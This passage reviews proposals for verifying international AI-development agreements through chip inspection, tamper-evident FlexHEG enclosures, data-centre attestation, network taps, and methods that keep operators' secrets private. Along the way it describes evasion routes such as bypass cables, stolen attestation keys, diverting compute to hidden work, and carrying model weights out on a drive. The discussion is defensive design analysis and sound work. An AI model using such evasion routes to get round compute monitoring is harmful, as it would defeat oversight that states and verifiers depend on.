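Baker describes three layers of defence against tampering: inspections of randomly chosen chips; video monitoring in data centres, in storage and in transit; and human sources. Baker tentatively considers the combination highly reliable, because similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. But an altered chip may look identical to an untouched one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy if they are tamper-evident to begin with. If they are not, s, the chance that an inspection detects tampering in an altered chip, could be close to zero for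 skilled laboratory work, and Baker's sampling would fail. The design therefore depends on seals or enclosures like those described next.

FlexHEG relies heavily on its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say that if the aim is to verify how chips are used, the enclosure needs only to be tamper-evident, as long as nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. If the device also has to guarantee how chips will be used in future, it must disable a chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* specifies that the tamper response should be separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

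Rival states may not trust a single manufacturer to build the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another.

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, notes that some chips already support attestation but that the existing features are piecemeal. Aarne proposes extending attestation to the whole data centre and combining it with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view. Customers might pay for proof that their data are safe, which would give companies a commercial reason to build such a system. The proposal still needs research and common standards.

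Cankaya assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips. The verifier would install simple devices that tap the network cables around groups of AI chips and send out only hashes of the traffic. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data onto a secured set of computers on site. At least three computers, trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party, would repeat the original calculations and compare results. The system would rely on continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, though seals and physically unclonable functions (PUFs) could help.

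The designs differ in how they would handle the bypass cable. In Baker's, an inspector who examined only the sampled chip would miss the cable, which is outside the chip. A camera would have to record the technician installing it, or the inspector would have to examine the power sensor too. A flexHEG processor monitors the chip's instructions and data from inside the enclosure, so a cable around an outside sensor wouldn't affect it. In Aarne's data centre, every signed statement would remain valid, and only the cameras and access records could reveal the tampering. Cankaya's system doesn't depend on power readings, but a hidden network cable around a tap would similarly let traffic go unmonitored.

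Aarne's proposal is the most vulnerable to a stolen signing key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that anyone who can certify new keys, such as the manufacturer, could in principle also produce valid attestations. FlexHEG relies on keys too, but its enclosure should erase them before a thief can read them. A key stolen from an AI chip wouldn't help an attacker defeat Cankaya's taps, because they are separate devices.

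Attestation can also be accurate but incomplete. Gloria Z describes an operator who runs approved work in one isolated part of a machine and prohibited work in another. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 10^15 operations a second, an operator who diverts 1% of their capacity would reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in roughly 100 days.

Cankaya proposes making it hard to get the results of hidden work out. The taps cover the network, and shielding and jamming should limit secret signals through radio or power lines to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. However, a technician could carry the same model out on a storage drive in a pocket, so the system needs guards. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people.

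The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can build a processor that rival states both trust. The flexHEG proposal argues that an open design and strict oversight of production would make this possible. Cankaya replies that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Attackers can also hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the circuit's layout, which makes the flaw nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope.

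Cankaya's approach is better suited to chips already in use, because it can in principle use ordinary components and is meant to be installed within weeks or months. But the paper is a working draft that doesn't explain how to install the system securely, and the system hasn't undergone adversarial testing. FlexHEG would be more useful where guards can't be present all the time.

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Physical inspection is "currently deployable", the highest grade. Remote attestation is "near-term" if it builds on existing commercial features, but "requires R&D", the third grade, if it must resist a state with physical access. FlexHEG and meters on chips also require R&D. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and 4 more years to deploy them widely. The taxonomy has no separate rating for network taps.

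The high grade for inspection mainly reflects how easily inspectors could visit a site, not how well they could recognise an altered chip. Ansari also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

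All of these designs give outsiders some view into the operator's building. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres already have security cameras, so much of the footage exists. But showing it to a rival could reveal how many racks the operator has, how the cables connect them, how the cooling works and which customers visit.

Telemetry can disclose even more. A verifier that learns that 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at an average of 4 × 10^14 operations a second can calculate that the operator used about 3 × 10^26 operations, perhaps for a new model. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI system used power, memory and temperature readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model. Gloria Z warns that the timing and volume of network traffic can help identify users, and that researchers have extracted secrets from a protected environment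 through performance counters. The same counters could help a verifier check an operator's claims, so more detailed monitoring can also increase the risk of exposing secrets.

Sampling limits what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

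To keep the raw data on site, software could review the footage there and send the verifier only alarms and hashes. The operator might interfere with that software, so the verifier should sometimes choose a stretch of footage at random and have trusted computers on site review it again.

Even hashes can leak simple data. If a power reading has only 10,000 possible values, the verifier can calculate the hash of each one and see which matches. The device should therefore combine each reading with a secret random number before calculating the hash. The operator would reveal that number only during a check.

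Restricted disclosure limits the answers that leave the site. Cankaya cites a system in which an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 10,000 answers carry at most 2.5 kilobytes. That is far too little to copy a model but enough for a page of text describing how to train one. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number. Short answers also make mistakes harder to investigate, so the operator may still have to show the original data after an alarm.

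Under joint control, nobody can open the records alone. The parties could encrypt the footage and split the key among the operator, the verifier and a neutral body, so that any two of them can unlock it. The operator then couldn't block an investigation by itself, but it would have to trust the neutral body not to help the verifier spy. Cankaya's system releases a result only if all the computers agree. This protects the operator better, but one faulty or compromised computer can block a result. The working paper therefore treats disagreement as grounds for an investigation, in which the parties must again determine whether the cause was a fault or tampering.
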